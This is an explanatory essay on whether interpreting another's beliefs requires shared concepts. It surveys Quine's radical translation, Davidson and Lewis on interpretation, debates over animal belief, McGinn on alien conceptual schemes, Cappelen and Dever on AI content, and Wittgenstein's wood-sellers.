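# Whether interpreting beliefs requires shared concepts, and whether conceptual differences must be discoverable

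## How does anyone work out what a stranger believes?

In the philosophy of language and mind, interpretation means finding out what a speaker's words mean and what the speaker believes and wants. People usually do this without noticing, because they share a language and much background with the speaker. In the second half of the twentieth century, philosophers took up the hard case of a stranger whose language and mind are both unknown. W. V. O. Quine set out one version in 1960, and Donald Davidson and David Lewis reworked it in the 1970s. Anyone who wants to say what an animal, an extraterrestrial or an artificial system thinks faces the same difficulty, because interpreters can describe its thoughts only in their own words.

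A woman at a bus stop looks at her watch and frowns. She believes that the number 12 is late. To have a belief is to take something to be the case, and what she takes to be the case, that the number 12 is late, is the content of her belief. The man next to her can have a belief with the same content and express it in Polish. A concept is a way of classifying or thinking about things that can recur in many different beliefs. The woman uses her concept of lateness again when she believes that her rent is late. Her two-year-old sees the same empty road and may well believe that no bus is there. He does not share her belief that the bus is late because lateness involves a timetable and he cannot think about timetables yet, not because he disagrees with her. So people can differ both in what they believe and in what they are able to believe.

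### The field linguist and the rabbit

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist among a people no outsider has met, with no interpreter, dictionary or related language to help her. She can observe only what strikes a speaker's senses and what he does, including the noises he makes. Quine called her task radical translation, and admitted that nobody does it in so pure a form, since a real linguist can usually recruit a chain of go-betweens.

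A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Rabbit" or "Lo, a rabbit". Waiting for the speaker to say more is a poor way to test her guess. Suppose his language has three short sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". If he sees a white rabbit and volunteers only one of them, she doesn't learn that he would have agreed to the other two. So she has to ask "Gavagai?" in many different situations and record whether he agrees, disagrees or does neither.

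For that she needs to know his words for yes and no. She can't rely on nods, because gestures differ between peoples. Suppose he often replies "Evet" or "Yok". She can repeat his own remarks back to him, and the word he usually answers with is probably "yes". She can also answer his remarks with each word in turn and see which leaves him calmer. If everything later goes badly, she drops the guess and makes another.

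The linguist can now collect what Quine called the stimulus meaning of a sentence, which is the class of stimulations that would prompt the speaker to agree to it, paired with the class that would prompt him to disagree. Prompting is causal, so a stimulation belongs in the first class only if the speaker could disagree before it and agree after it. This excludes stimulations that merely happen to be present when he agrees. For example, a man who knows that someone is away tracking a giraffe will agree to that all day, whatever is in front of him. Quine spoke of stimulations rather than rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would also prompt the speaker to agree. If "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning, the linguist has ordinary inductive evidence that the two sentences match.

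Matching the sentences leaves open what the word "gavagai" applies to. It could apply to rabbits, to rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life), or to rabbit parts still attached to the rabbit. It could also name the single scattered object that all the world's rabbits make up, or rabbithood, a property present wherever a rabbit is. When any of these is in view, so are the others, and anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of one and a part of one.

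Asking "Is this the same gavagai as that one?" does not settle whether gavagais are rabbits or stages of rabbits, because the linguist must first work out which of the stranger's expressions means "the same". Suppose she points twice at one rabbit, a minute apart, tries out a likely expression, and the speaker agrees. If she translates the expression as "is the same as", gavagais are rabbits, since two stages a minute apart are not the same stage. If she translates it as "is a stage of the same animal as", gavagais are stages, and the speaker's answer is just as correct. She can adjust her translations of plurals and articles to suit either choice. Quine called such guesses analytical hypotheses, and held that rival sets of them could fit everything a speaker says or would say.

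In practice any linguist would write "rabbit". Quine agreed, because linguists expect a short word to go with a conspicuous whole thing. But he considered this a working rule that they bring with them, not a discovery about the speaker. He also went well beyond doubt, arguing that there is no fact that could make a typical analytical hypothesis right or wrong. He thought two complete translation manuals could disagree even about whole sentences, with one giving a truth where the other gives a falsehood. The rabbit example supports his claim about words much better than his claim about sentences. Quine offered no actual pair of rival manuals, because making a second would mean doing all the work of translation again. He argued instead from how limited the data are.

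### Solving for belief and meaning together

Davidson also starts with a stranger, but while Quine's linguist pairs the stranger's sentences with her own, Davidson's radical interpreter uses her own sentences to state the conditions under which the stranger's are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* sets out the method in stages. The interpreter first notes that a speaker holds "Gavagai!" true on Saturday at noon, with a rabbit in view. After enough such cases, she generalises that speakers of this language hold the sentence true when, and only when, a rabbit is visible to them. She treats this as evidence for a claim about meaning, that "Gavagai!" is true for a speaker at a time if and only if a rabbit is visible to that speaker at that time. A finished theory would have a finite set of rules about words and how they combine, from which a claim of this form would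 follow for every sentence of the language.

An interpreter's evidence is which sentences a speaker holds true, and when. Holding a sentence true is already a state of mind, but she can often recognize it without knowing what the sentence means or which belief leads the speaker to hold it true.

Moving from the generalisation to the claim about meaning is the hard step, because which sentences a person holds true depends on both what the sentences mean and what the person believes. Davidson called holding true a "vector of two forces". An interpreter who knew either the beliefs or the meanings could work out the other, but the radical interpreter knows neither. Davidson concludes in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that the interpreter's theory must interpret the utterances and specify some of the beliefs at the same time.

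A small invented case shows the problem. The stranger is Sela, and the interpreter already knows her signs for yes and no.

| Situation | What Sela does | What the interpreter concludes for now |
|---|---|---|
| Monday noon, rain | Holds "Tiru" true | "Tiru" is true when it is raining |
| Tuesday noon, dry | Rejects "Tiru", holds "Tiru ma" true | "ma" works like "not" |
| Wednesday night, rain | Holds "Tiru", "Oshe" and "Tiru ka oshe" true, having rejected "Oshe" and "Tiru ka oshe" on Monday | "Oshe" is true when it is dark; "ka" works like "and" |
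| Thursday noon, dry, Sela indoors while a gardener hoses the roof | Holds "Tiru" true | Either Monday's conclusion was wrong or Sela is |

The conclusions for the first three days seem obvious only because the interpreter has assumed that Sela notices rain and recognizes it as rain. Without that assumption, Monday's observation fits other pairs of meaning and belief. "Tiru" could mean that it is snowing, if Sela takes the falling water for snow. It could mean that it is dry, if Sela believes so while standing there soaked. Tuesday's observation does not refute this last reading, since Sela may reject "Tiru" that day because she believes, in full sunshine, that it is raining. An interpreter willing to attribute a new mistake to Sela for every verdict can defend such readings indefinitely.

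The principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must take a speaker to be right about most things, solves this problem. Quine took the name from the philosopher Neil Wilson and used the idea mainly for logic. He argued that if a translation makes people accept sentences of the form "p and not p", the translator has more probably made a mistake than discovered a people without logic. Davidson relied on the principle more heavily, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates his version into two parts, coherence and correspondence. Coherence means the interpreter assumes that the speaker reasons by the laws of logic, which lets her pick out "ma" and "ka". Correspondence means she assumes that the speaker believes, about things in plain view, what she herself would believe in the speaker's position. Once she has fixed the belief this way, she can work out what the speaker's words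 mean.

Davidson thought that someone whose behaviour had no such consistency would have no language or thoughts to interpret. He therefore did not regard the assumption of consistency as politeness, or as a hypothesis about how clever the stranger is. This is the most contentious part of the method, because the fact that an interpreter cannot start without the assumption does not by itself make it true of the stranger.

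### Charity or humanity

Thursday's case tests how we should read the principle of charity. If charity means attributing as many true beliefs as possible, the interpreter should revise the translation. Perhaps "Tiru" is true whenever water is drumming on something, in which case Sela has been right all four days. Most people would sooner say that "Tiru" concerns rain and that Sela, hearing water on the roof, made a natural mistake. Their reading would gain support if she stepped outside, saw the hose and took back "Tiru" while the water was still drumming, since "Tiru" would still be true under the revised meaning.

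Davidson could accept this. He sometimes wrote of maximising agreement between interpreter and speaker, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that wording misleading, because his interpreter may ascribe a false belief whenever what she knows about the speaker makes that more reasonable than ascribing a true one.

Richard Grandy's principle of humanity, from *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973), is the main alternative to charity. Under this principle, the interpreter should prefer the reading on which the stranger's beliefs and desires relate to one another, and to the world, much as her own do. Roughly, she ascribes the attitudes she would expect to have in the stranger's circumstances, including the mistakes. The two principles differ most clearly when circumstances mislead nearly everyone. For example, a people without telescopes might believe that the sun travels round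 the earth. An interpreter who counts truths has a reason to look for another meaning that would make them right about the sky. One who follows Grandy can accept that they are wrong, as she would have been in their place. But she has to be able to imagine herself in their place, which is easy enough with Sela and much harder with a creature whose senses and wants are nothing like hers.

### Karl

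Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave the interpreter far more evidence than Quine or Davidson did. She wants to understand a man named Karl, and she knows everything about him as a physical system: how he moves, what light and sound he absorbs, the mass and charge of every particle in him, his whole physical history, and what causes what. From this she has to derive Karl's beliefs and desires, expressed both in our language and in his, and the meanings of his sentences. Davidson's evidence is behaviour, above all speech. Lewis also included facts about the inside of the speaker's head, which Quine had excluded on principle because he was studying the usage that a society teaches.

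Lewis asked of a person's beliefs, desires and meanings, "how do the facts determine these facts?" He used an all-knowing interpreter to dramatise this question, not to describe an investigation that anyone could carry out. He answered with six constraints drawn from common sense about persons. Karl, the person being interpreted, should believe and want roughly what he ought to. His beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for his bodily movements. He should generally take part in a convention of speaking truthfully. The meanings of his sentences should follow from finite and fairly simple rules. His beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say. They should also be the same beliefs whether he states them in his language or we state them in ours.

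Lewis called his first constraint charity, but the version he preferred is close to Grandy's. On this version, Karl, the person being interpreted, shares with his interpreters approximately the same way of learning from evidence and the same basic values, and their opinions differ because of their different life histories. If Karl's life history would have led anyone to a mistaken belief, the interpreter should attribute that belief to him.

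Despite the extra data, Lewis's constraints use the physical record mostly for Karl's behaviour, his dispositions to speak, and his history of evidence and training. None of them is a rule for inferring a belief directly from a pattern of neurons. Lewis disagreed with Davidson more sharply about where to begin. He treated Davidson's problem as one part of his own, and suspected that this part has no determinate answer when taken alone. He preferred to work out beliefs and desires first, from behaviour of every kind, treating speech as just more behaviour, and then to work out meanings. An interpreter could in principle complete the first stage for a creature with no language. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) conceded that he had put the question too individualistically by asking about Karl without considering others of his kind.

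The three philosophers also disagree about how much the procedure settles. Quine concluded that, beyond a certain point, there is no fact about what the stranger means. Davidson accepted that several theories may fit equally well, but compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same temperatures in different numbers. Lewis allowed some indeterminacy about individual words, and some where no solution fits every constraint perfectly. But he believed that two perfect solutions could not give Karl different beliefs. He wrote that if somebody proved they could, that would show only that a constraint was still missing. He called this a credo and gave no argument for it.

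### What the procedure takes for granted

All of these interpreters finish with a statement in their own words. Lewis made this part of the problem, which includes finding what Karl believes as expressed in our language. The procedure may therefore need shared concepts. Sela's interpreter can write "it is raining" because she has the concept of rain. It is much less clear what she should write if "Tiru" stood for a category of weather that had never occurred to her. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, thought it unlikely that anyone could intelligibly ascribe complex attitudes to a speaker without translating the speaker's words, and argued that the idea of a wholly untranslatable language makes no sense.

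Some differences in concepts plainly show up when an interpreter questions a speaker. Quine mentions islanders who speak of pelicans as their half-brothers. They have a short sentence to which a man will agree on seeing either a pelican or one of his half-brothers, but presumably no equally short one for half-brothers only. English has a short sentence for half-brothers only, but none that covers both. A linguist can establish this from the speakers' yes and no answers alone. But a difference between thinking of rabbits and thinking of rabbit stages might leave no trace in anything the speaker ever did. Quine was not sure that it even makes sense to ask how much of a translator's success comes from a real kinship of outlook and how much from her own ingenuity or luck. Interpretationists, who hold that a person has a belief if the best interpretation of that person ascribes it, and only then,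 have a reason to deny that there are differences no interpretation could capture. Someone who thinks that beliefs come first, and that interpreters merely try to track them, can allow that two minds might differ in their concepts without anyone ever being able to tell.

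## Must we have a concept ourselves to say that someone else has it?

Sela's interpreter can complete "Sela believes that" only with one of the interpreter's own sentences. Davidson built his analysis of reported speech in *On Saying That* around this feature. On his analysis, a speaker who says "Galileo said that the earth moves" utters the words "the earth moves" and uses "that" to point to them as a match for something Galileo said. Davidson expected the approach to extend to reports of belief. Even if his account of the grammar is wrong, the person who reports a belief supplies the words, and she can supply only words she understands.

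On this view, if Sela's belief involves a concept the interpreter lacks, none of the interpreter's sentences has the same content as the belief. So the interpreter can say what Sela believes only when they share the concepts involved.

She could still mention the belief in some other way. In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, a chapter of his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Stephen Stich notes that his students sometimes speak of "Stich's favorite belief". If asked what it was, they would say it is the belief that Ouagadougou is the capital of Upper Volta. The phrase "Stich's favorite belief" picks out a belief without giving its content, and the argument is only about giving the content. Philosophers have tested the argument mostly on animals, since dogs seem to have beliefs and clearly lack many of our concepts.

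### The cat in the oak

Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a neighbour's cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this, runs on to the oak, paws the trunk and barks into the branches. People watching from a window would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that they would have the right sort of evidence for that claim.

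In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson doubted that "the dog thinks the cat went up the oak" reports a belief at all. If the oak is the oldest tree in sight, he could not see what would settle whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, or whether it thinks this is the tree the cat climbed last time. Such questions have answers when we ask them about a person. A woman can believe that the cat is in the oak without believing that it is in the oldest tree in sight, because she may not know how old the oak is. Philosophers call belief reports opaque because swapping one description of a thing for another can turn a true report into a false one.

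We might avoid the problem with a more cautious report, saying of that particular tree that the dog thinks the cat went up it, and leaving open how the dog thinks of the tree. Davidson replied that the dog must still think of it in some way. He argued that to think of it as a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. He gave no fixed list, but he thought that without many such beliefs there was no reason to call any belief a belief about a tree.

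Davidson had said much the same about people in "Thought and Talk" (1975), in a passage that Stich (1979) quotes at length in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*. Davidson asked how sure we are that some of the ancients believed that the earth was flat. The earth is one of several large, cool bodies that circle a hot star, and if a man believes none of this, is it certain that he is thinking about the earth? Davidson left the question open and wanted only to shake our confidence. Most people will probably stay confident, because the ancients walked on the earth, farmed it and drew maps of it. The dog is also in contact with the oak, since its paws are on the tree. Such contact may help settle what a thought is about, a role that Davidson gave to general beliefs about the thing.

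Davidson conceded that these considerations suggest only that there can't be much thought without language. To show that there can be none, he argued that a creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, and that it has this concept only if it has a language. He supported the first claim with the example of surprise. Suppose he believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties it and finds none. To be surprised, he must notice that what he believed was false, whereas a creature with no concept of belief might still be startled. Davidson also acknowledged that we explain and predict what dogs do by crediting them with beliefs, and that we have no better method. He compared this to an onlooker who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and supposes, perhaps with good reason but wrongly, that one of them wants to destroy an aeroplane.

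Adina Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, rejects both parts of Davidson's case. She thinks the argument from definite content is fallacious. Even if beliefs and sentences both have definite content, belief requires language only if nothing except language can have such content, and Davidson never showed that. In response to the two-step argument, she distinguishes several meanings of "the concept of belief". On the most demanding, a creature has the concept only if it can pass a test of attributing false beliefs to others. Most three-year-olds fail the standard version of that test, yet hardly anyone infers that they have no beliefs. On less demanding meanings, Roskies argues, research on infants and animals gives reason to reject one premise or another. The premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning between them, and then the conclusion does not follow. She also points out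 that Davidson would not refuse to attribute beliefs to a person who stayed silent. His own method makes sense of behaviour by finding beliefs and desires that would explain it, and it seems that much animal behaviour can be explained in the same way.

### Fido, Mrs. T and the future scientist

Stich used a different dog, Fido, who watches his master bury a meaty bone in the yard, then goes out and paws at the spot. The obvious explanation is that Fido wants the bone and believes there is a meaty bone buried in the yard, but Stich argues that we should not attribute this belief to him. Fido has no idea where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the tiny bones of the middle ear or the collar bone of a blue whale, and he could not tell a real bone from a plastic one with the right flavouring. Stich argues that if a person were this ignorant about bones and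 could never learn better, we would not say that he had beliefs about them. The same reasoning applies to meat, yards and burying.

David Armstrong had suggested in 1973 that we have trouble saying what a dog believes only because we don't know enough about its concepts. He thought these pick out roughly the same things as ours, and that animal psychologists might take generations to find out exactly what they are. Stich imagined that the psychologists had finished. They have a list of shapes, textures and organic molecules, and Fido shows his bone-recognising behaviour when, and only when, an object has the properties on the list. If someone now puts such a bone in front of him, "Fido believes that there is a bone in front of him" is no more accurate than before. "Fido believes that there is an object in front of him with such-and-such a geometry and chemistry" is worse, since nobody could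 believe that without knowing a good deal of geometry and chemistry. The psychologists still can't say what Fido believes, even though they know exactly which things fall under his concept.

Stich's explanation was that we comfortably give content to someone's beliefs only when the person has a broad network of related beliefs much like our own. Davidson required the background beliefs to be mostly true, while Stich required the believer and the reporter to share them. In his 1983 book, Stich developed this into a general account of belief reports. Roughly, if I say that someone believes that p, I am saying that she is in a state similar to the one I would express by saying "p". Stich's later restatement, *Replies to Critics*, mentions two kinds of similarity that matter. One is ideological similarity, which is how far her whole stock of beliefs resembles mine. The other is whether the words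 she would use to express her belief refer to the same things as the words I use.

Stich illustrated ideological similarity with a thought experiment based on a real woman, Mrs. T. She was born in 1880, followed politics keenly, and was deeply shocked by President McKinley's assassination in 1901. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, forgetting first recent events, then who the president was, and later who George Washington was. Shortly before her death someone asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she answered at once, "He was assassinated." But she could not say whether assassinated people die, what death is, or whether she herself was dead. Stich thought that by this stage we would no longer say that she believed McKinley was assassinated, although she still had the words. In his view, that description fitted her less and less well as she lost her other beliefs, and there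 was no particular day on which the belief disappeared.

On this account, belief reports are vague, depend on context and vary with the observer, because they compare the subject with the speaker. The stranger the subject, the worse every available report fits. Stich concluded in 1983 that ordinary belief reports were a poor basis for a science of behaviour. He later became much less sure, partly because several flourishing branches of psychology appear to rely on them. He also came to doubt his evidence, which consisted of his own intuitions about imaginary cases and those of a few colleagues and graduate students. In ordinary practice, people attribute beliefs more freely than Mrs. T's case suggests. Stich observes that they sometimes attribute a belief with the same content to Einstein, to someone with brain damage and to a dog.

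In his 1979 paper Stich gave a good reason not to conclude that a creature has no beliefs just because we cannot say what it believes. His example is a scientist in the distant future who is teaching her students the accepted theory of the day. If the theory differs enough from anything we know, we cannot say what she believes, but it would be absurd to infer that she believes nothing. Stich thought that our ordinary concept of belief has two parts, which normally go together. A belief is a state that perception and inference produce and that combines with desires to cause action, and it is also a state whose content we can express. The future scientist's states, like Fido's, fit the first part but not the second. Stich thought that the ordinary concept did not settle whether such states count as beliefs.

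He worried that a belief whose content nobody could express would have no obvious truth conditions. But he had argued only that *we* could not express the content, and a belief can be true or false even if we have no sentence for it. The future scientist's theory can be false, and others may later refute it. Fido can be wrong about where to dig.

### How much precision does an explanation need?

Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, take up Stich's version of the challenge and reject both of its premises, which are that we may credit animals with beliefs only if we can say which ones, and that we can never say which ones. They reply to the first by describing how an observer could tell that an animal has beliefs before knowing what they are. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest. The smell of oleic acid triggers this behaviour, so anyone who knows that an ant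 has detected the smell can roughly predict what the ant will do next. The piping plover, a small shorebird, is a harder case. When a predator comes near its nest, the bird pretends to have a broken wing and lures the predator away. It can learn which people are harmless, but recognizing a threat near the nest still leads to the same display.

A belief can lead to many actions, depending on what else the believer thinks and wants. A man who believes that the sun is shining may go to the beach to get a tan or stay at home to avoid skin cancer. So an experimenter can test whether an animal puts one piece of information to new uses in new situations. Animals do this to different degrees, and sometimes an animal does it with only some of its information. Vervet monkeys have one way of fleeing from eagles, another for snakes and another for leopards, but they use what they know about social relations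 in many ways. Starzak and Newen hold that the more freely an animal can use information, the more closely its states resemble human beliefs.

They reply to the second premise that we have never demanded exact content, even for people. A boy called Davy comes home crying after his first day with a new teacher, Ms. Sanchez, who is Mexican. His mother tells his father that Davy thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. Davy doesn't know that she is Mexican, but the report still explains why he is crying. No two people have exactly the same network of beliefs, so if reports required a perfect match, nobody could report anyone else's beliefs.

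This is a good answer about Davy, and probably about the dog. But Davy's mother has more concepts than the report needs, while Davy has fewer. An interpreter who lacks the concept she is trying to report is in the opposite position, and can use the same method only if she can already pick out the things the concept applies to. When the interpreter and the subject both lack something, the reports are useful but slightly inaccurate. *Animals, thoughts and concepts* argues that even simple thoughts fit animals awkwardly, because our rich way of talking about thought has connections that go beyond anything the animals do.

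Beck (2019), in *Can we really know what animals are thinking?*, thinks the awkwardness has a deeper source than missing vocabulary. He discusses Sarah, a research chimpanzee who chose a stick when experimenters showed her a person struggling to reach some bananas, and a key when they showed her a person stuck in a cage. The researchers concluded that she had the concepts of intention, belief and knowledge. Others objected that these human concepts might not capture how she saw things, and hundreds of further studies of chimpanzees have not ended the argument. Teaching Sarah a simple language didn't help much, because the researchers then had to work out what her words meant.

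Beck suggests that animal thoughts may not have parts that correspond to words. He compares describing them to translating the Mona Lisa into words. "A woman smirking slyly" is true of the painting, but there are many ways to smirk slyly and the painting shows just one. A list giving the colour of every point on the canvas would let someone reproduce the painting, but it would be about coloured points rather than the woman depicted. The list of shapes and molecules for Fido's bones fails in a similar way, because it gives the conditions for a response in terms that have no place in the dog's view of the bone.

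Beck may well be right that exact translation fails where two kinds of thought have different structures. His evidence that animal thought has a different structure is weaker. He points out that even animals who learn some language never master the grammar that three-year-olds pick up easily. But this is direct evidence only of what they can learn to do with our sentences, and indirect evidence of how they think. In any case, he allows that we can describe animal thoughts approximately, just not precisely.

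### McGinn's dilemma

In *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, Colin McGinn makes the stronger claim that we cannot even form the idea of a completely alien conceptual scheme, meaning a whole system of concepts that has nothing in common with ours. To have a concept of someone else's concept of red, I have to be able to think about red, so I must have the concept of red myself. If I can think about his concepts in this way, I share them, and they are not alien. If I don't have his concepts, I can only point at him and say "his conceptual scheme", which McGinn thinks gives me no conception of what I am referring to. He contrasts this with alien anatomy, which I could look at and describe without having a body like the alien's.

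The argument is strong if those are the only two options. But the psychologists who studied Fido did more than point, and they did not come to share his concept. They learned which things he treats as bones, which fakes fool him, and what he does when he finds one. McGinn could say that this is knowledge of Fido's behaviour and of the objects around him, and that it gives us no conception of how Fido thinks of those objects. That seems right, but it is still knowledge *about* his concept, gained by watching him. Similarly, a child might say that her grandmother is worried about something called a mortgage. The child knows that it has to do with the house and with money, and that missing a payment is bad, so her remark has some content even though she could not explain what a mortgage is.

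McGinn would answer that the child and her grandmother share nearly all their other concepts, and that his dilemma applies only where there is no overlap. He says we have no difficulty understanding the ways of thinking that anthropologists and historians describe, because those overlap with ours. This restriction protects his argument, but it leaves open the more ordinary question of how to report a belief that involves one or two concepts we lack.

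He also grants that wholly alien thinkers may exist, and claims only that we cannot conceive of what it would be for them to have alien concepts. He compares this to Hume's view that our words for causal necessity may refer to something real that we don't understand. If we can refer to alien concepts in that way, we can at least ask whether there are any. McGinn adds, reasonably, that we might be wrong to call them concepts, since what goes on in such minds may be too different from our thinking for the word to apply.

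### Possessing, acquiring and describing a concept

To possess a concept is to be able to think with it now. Someone can acquire a concept if she can learn to think with it, and she can describe it if she can say what it does without thinking with it. The argument that began with Sela's interpreter looks very different depending on which of these abilities it requires.

Suppose that Sela's people call some mornings "marru". Some of these mornings are cloudy and some are sunny, and at first the interpreter sees no pattern. After taking measurements for a few months, she finds that they use the word when the air is dry and the wind is coming off the land. She can now predict, with her instruments, when Sela will say it. She also notices that on marru mornings people leave their nets at home and visit relatives. She can describe the concept quite well, but she can't yet use it to say what Sela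 believes. Sela knows nothing about humidity readings, so "Sela believes that the humidity is low and the wind is coming off the land" misstates her belief, just as the chemical description misstated Fido's.

The interpreter stays for another year. She begins to recognize a marru morning when she opens the door, without checking her instruments. She makes mistakes, Sela corrects her, and she starts to draw the same conclusions as Sela. One day she thinks it is marru and leaves her net at home. She now has the concept and can write in her notebook, "Sela believes that it is marru." She could not have written this with understanding when she arrived. So the argument is wrong if it requires an interpreter to have the relevant concepts before she starts, because she can acquire some of them along the way.

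Her sister, reading the notebook at home, won't understand the entry, and the interpreter may find no English phrase that would do as a replacement. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, described this situation in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983). Translating, in his sense, means replacing a text in one language with an equivalent text in another language whose words already have their meanings. Kuhn argued that people can learn to speak and understand a language without being able to translate all of it into the one they started with. He thought Quine's field linguist was really a language learner. She might learn to recognize gavagais by features that English speakers had never noticed and had no words for. She could then use "gavagai" correctly and even add it to her English, but she would not have translated it into the English that existed before.

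Kuhn used this distinction to defend his claim that successive scientific theories can be incommensurable, meaning that no common language can express both without loss. It also answers the natural objection that a historian who explains an old theory in modern English must have translated it, because she may instead have taught her readers some of the old language.

We can add a foreign word to our own language in two different ways. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, illustrate this with an artificial system that sorts things by a feature for which we have no word. We might introduce the word "gloobish" and define it as "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". Cappelen and Dever call this semantic deference, because the word's meaning includes a reference to the system. Or we might use "gloobish" to mean just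 the feature itself, whatever that is. We still rely on the system to give the word its meaning, but the system is not part of that meaning. They call this metasemantic deference, since metasemantics is the account of what makes a word mean what it does.

Semantic deference is easy but achieves little. Cappelen and Dever point out that we could stipulate in the same way that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek. Someone who knows no Greek would learn nothing about the poem from this. If we use semantic deference to report Sela's belief, we get "Sela believes that it is what her people call marru". This is the wrong belief, because Sela is thinking about the morning and could think the same thing if her people had used another word for it. Much like "Stich's favorite belief", the report picks out a concept without expressing it.

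Metasemantic deference, which is using a word to mean what someone else means by it, would give the sister at home a better report. People often do this in their own language. A patient can believe that he has arthritis while knowing little about it, because he means by the word what his doctor means. If the sister means by "marru" what the interpreter means, and the interpreter means what Sela means, the sister can truly say that Sela believes it is marru. But she would understand very little of what she had said, and she could not tell a marru morning from any other. So a reporter can sometimes express the right content with only a weak grasp of the concept. This makes the argument's demand for shared concepts easier to meet, but it also makes meeting that demand less valuable.

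Cappelen and Dever doubt that metasemantic deference always works. It may require respect for someone who knows more, and an artificial system might not know anything in the relevant sense. Deference that passes meanings between people might also fail to pass them to us from a very different kind of speaker. Neither problem arises with Sela, since the interpreter can ask her questions and she can correct the interpreter.

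A new word also helps only if there is a place for it in a sentence. "Marru" goes where "raining" goes, and "gloobish" goes where "heavy" goes. If Beck is right that some thoughts are not made of word-like parts, adding vocabulary will not let us express them. For such cases Cappelen and Dever propose "bridging", which means finding a content of our own that corresponds to the foreign one without being the same. For instance, some philosophers think that "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything. A listener can still treat it as corresponding to "I am in pain", which does state something, and respond sensibly. Similarly, a description of a painting can capture part of what the painting shows. Bridging lets an interpreter understand much of what a thinker is doing without sharing the thinker's concepts, but the words she puts after "believes that" will only approximate what the thinker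 believes.

Only a modest version of the argument therefore survives. To state exactly what someone believes, and to understand the statement, a person must have the concepts involved when she makes it. Sela's interpreter did not need them in advance. Before she had the concept of marru, she could already predict when Sela would use the word and explain what Sela did next. If the interpreter had never learned the concept, that would have shown a limit in her own understanding, and Sela would still have believed that it was marru.

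## Why think that another group's concepts could be unintelligible to us?

Sela's interpreter took a year to learn "marru", even though she and Sela already shared the concepts of mornings, wind, nets and relatives, and Sela was there to correct her. Some philosophers, linguists and historians have thought that another group could differ from us so much that we might never come to understand its concepts. Davidson, who rejected this idea, distinguished two versions of it. In a total failure of translation, we can translate no significant range of the other group's sentences into our language. In a partial failure, we can translate some range of them but not the rest. Two of the four arguments considered here support partial failure at most.

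### The wood-sellers

In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, which collects notes from 1937 to 1944, Ludwig Wittgenstein considers how people might price wood. They could charge by volume or weight, charge by the age and strength of the woodcutter, or let everyone take what they like for a fixed fee. These practices are all easy to understand. He then imagines people who pile timber in heaps of varying heights and charge by the area of ground each heap covers. They justify this by saying that of course anyone who buys more timber must pay more.

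Suppose their rate is one silver coin per square metre. A heap two metres long, two metres wide and three metres high contains 12 cubic metres and costs 4 coins. If the seller spreads the same logs one metre deep over 12 square metres, they cost 12 coins. Wittgenstein considers doing something like this in front of the wood-sellers, to show them that the buyer of the wider heap gets no more wood. They might see their mistake, but they might also reply that now it is a lot of wood, and so it costs more. In that case, he says, we would presumably conclude that they do not mean what we mean by "a lot of wood", and that they have a quite different system of payment.

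We can describe much of what these people do, and once we know the rate we can predict every price, but we don't understand what they think they are charging for. In *Wittgenstein and Logical Necessity* (1965), Barry Stroud asked what else would have to be true of them. For them, a plank standing on its edge would become more wood when somebody laid it flat. A man could pick up as much wood as he could possibly lift, drop it, and find that he had been lifting more than that. He couldn't tell from the amount of wood he bought whether he could build a house with it. Stroud thought that the example seems intelligible only because Wittgenstein leaves out nearly everything else about these people's lives. Riegelnik, in *Understanding Wittgenstein's Wood Sellers*, summarises Stroud as holding that the more we project our own categories onto them, the less intelligible they become. John Canfield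 disputed this view.

Patrice Philie, in *Wittgenstein on Logical Necessity*, uses Stroud's reading to distinguish conceiving of a people with a different form of life (roughly, different shared activities, training and natural reactions) from conceiving of the concepts that go with it. We can conceive of people who add two to two and say "five", but we can't think what they would be thinking, because we can't conceive of adding two to two and not getting four.

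David Cerbone doubts that the wood-sellers have any such hidden thought. In a chapter of Crary and Read's *The New Wittgenstein* (2000), he retells the story with a foreign word. The people call a heap that covers more ground "plonk wood" and pay more silver for it. When someone spreads a heap out, they say it is "now plonk wood". They also say "plonk silver" when they ask for more coins. An observer would have no reason to assume that "plonk" means "more". She might guess that it means "more valuable", perhaps because these people find wide heaps beautiful or have religious beliefs about them. Wittgenstein's version is so baffling because the wood-sellers speak our language, and we assume they mean what we mean by "more".

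Cerbone connects the story with the logician Gottlob Frege, who imagined beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours. Frege called this a hitherto unknown kind of madness, and Wittgenstein complained that he never said what it would be like. Quine's distrust of translations that make people illogical suggests that nobody could say. If a man applied all our logical laws for "or" to "and", and vice versa, we would conclude that he had swapped the words. Cerbone concludes that the idea of illogical thought is an illusion, so there is nothing there for us to fail to understand.

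Tripodi (2013), in *Wittgenstein*, finds it implausible that Wittgenstein made up such cases only to expose an illusion, since one would have been enough for that. He invented many, including people whose numbers stop at five and people who measure with elastic rulers. Tripodi also considers, as a rival reading, a view that goes back to Descartes, who held that God could have made one and two add up to something other than three, and that we must accept this even though we can't understand how it could be so. Anyone who believes in unintelligible concepts similarly needs a reason to accept that they exist even though we can't grasp what they are.

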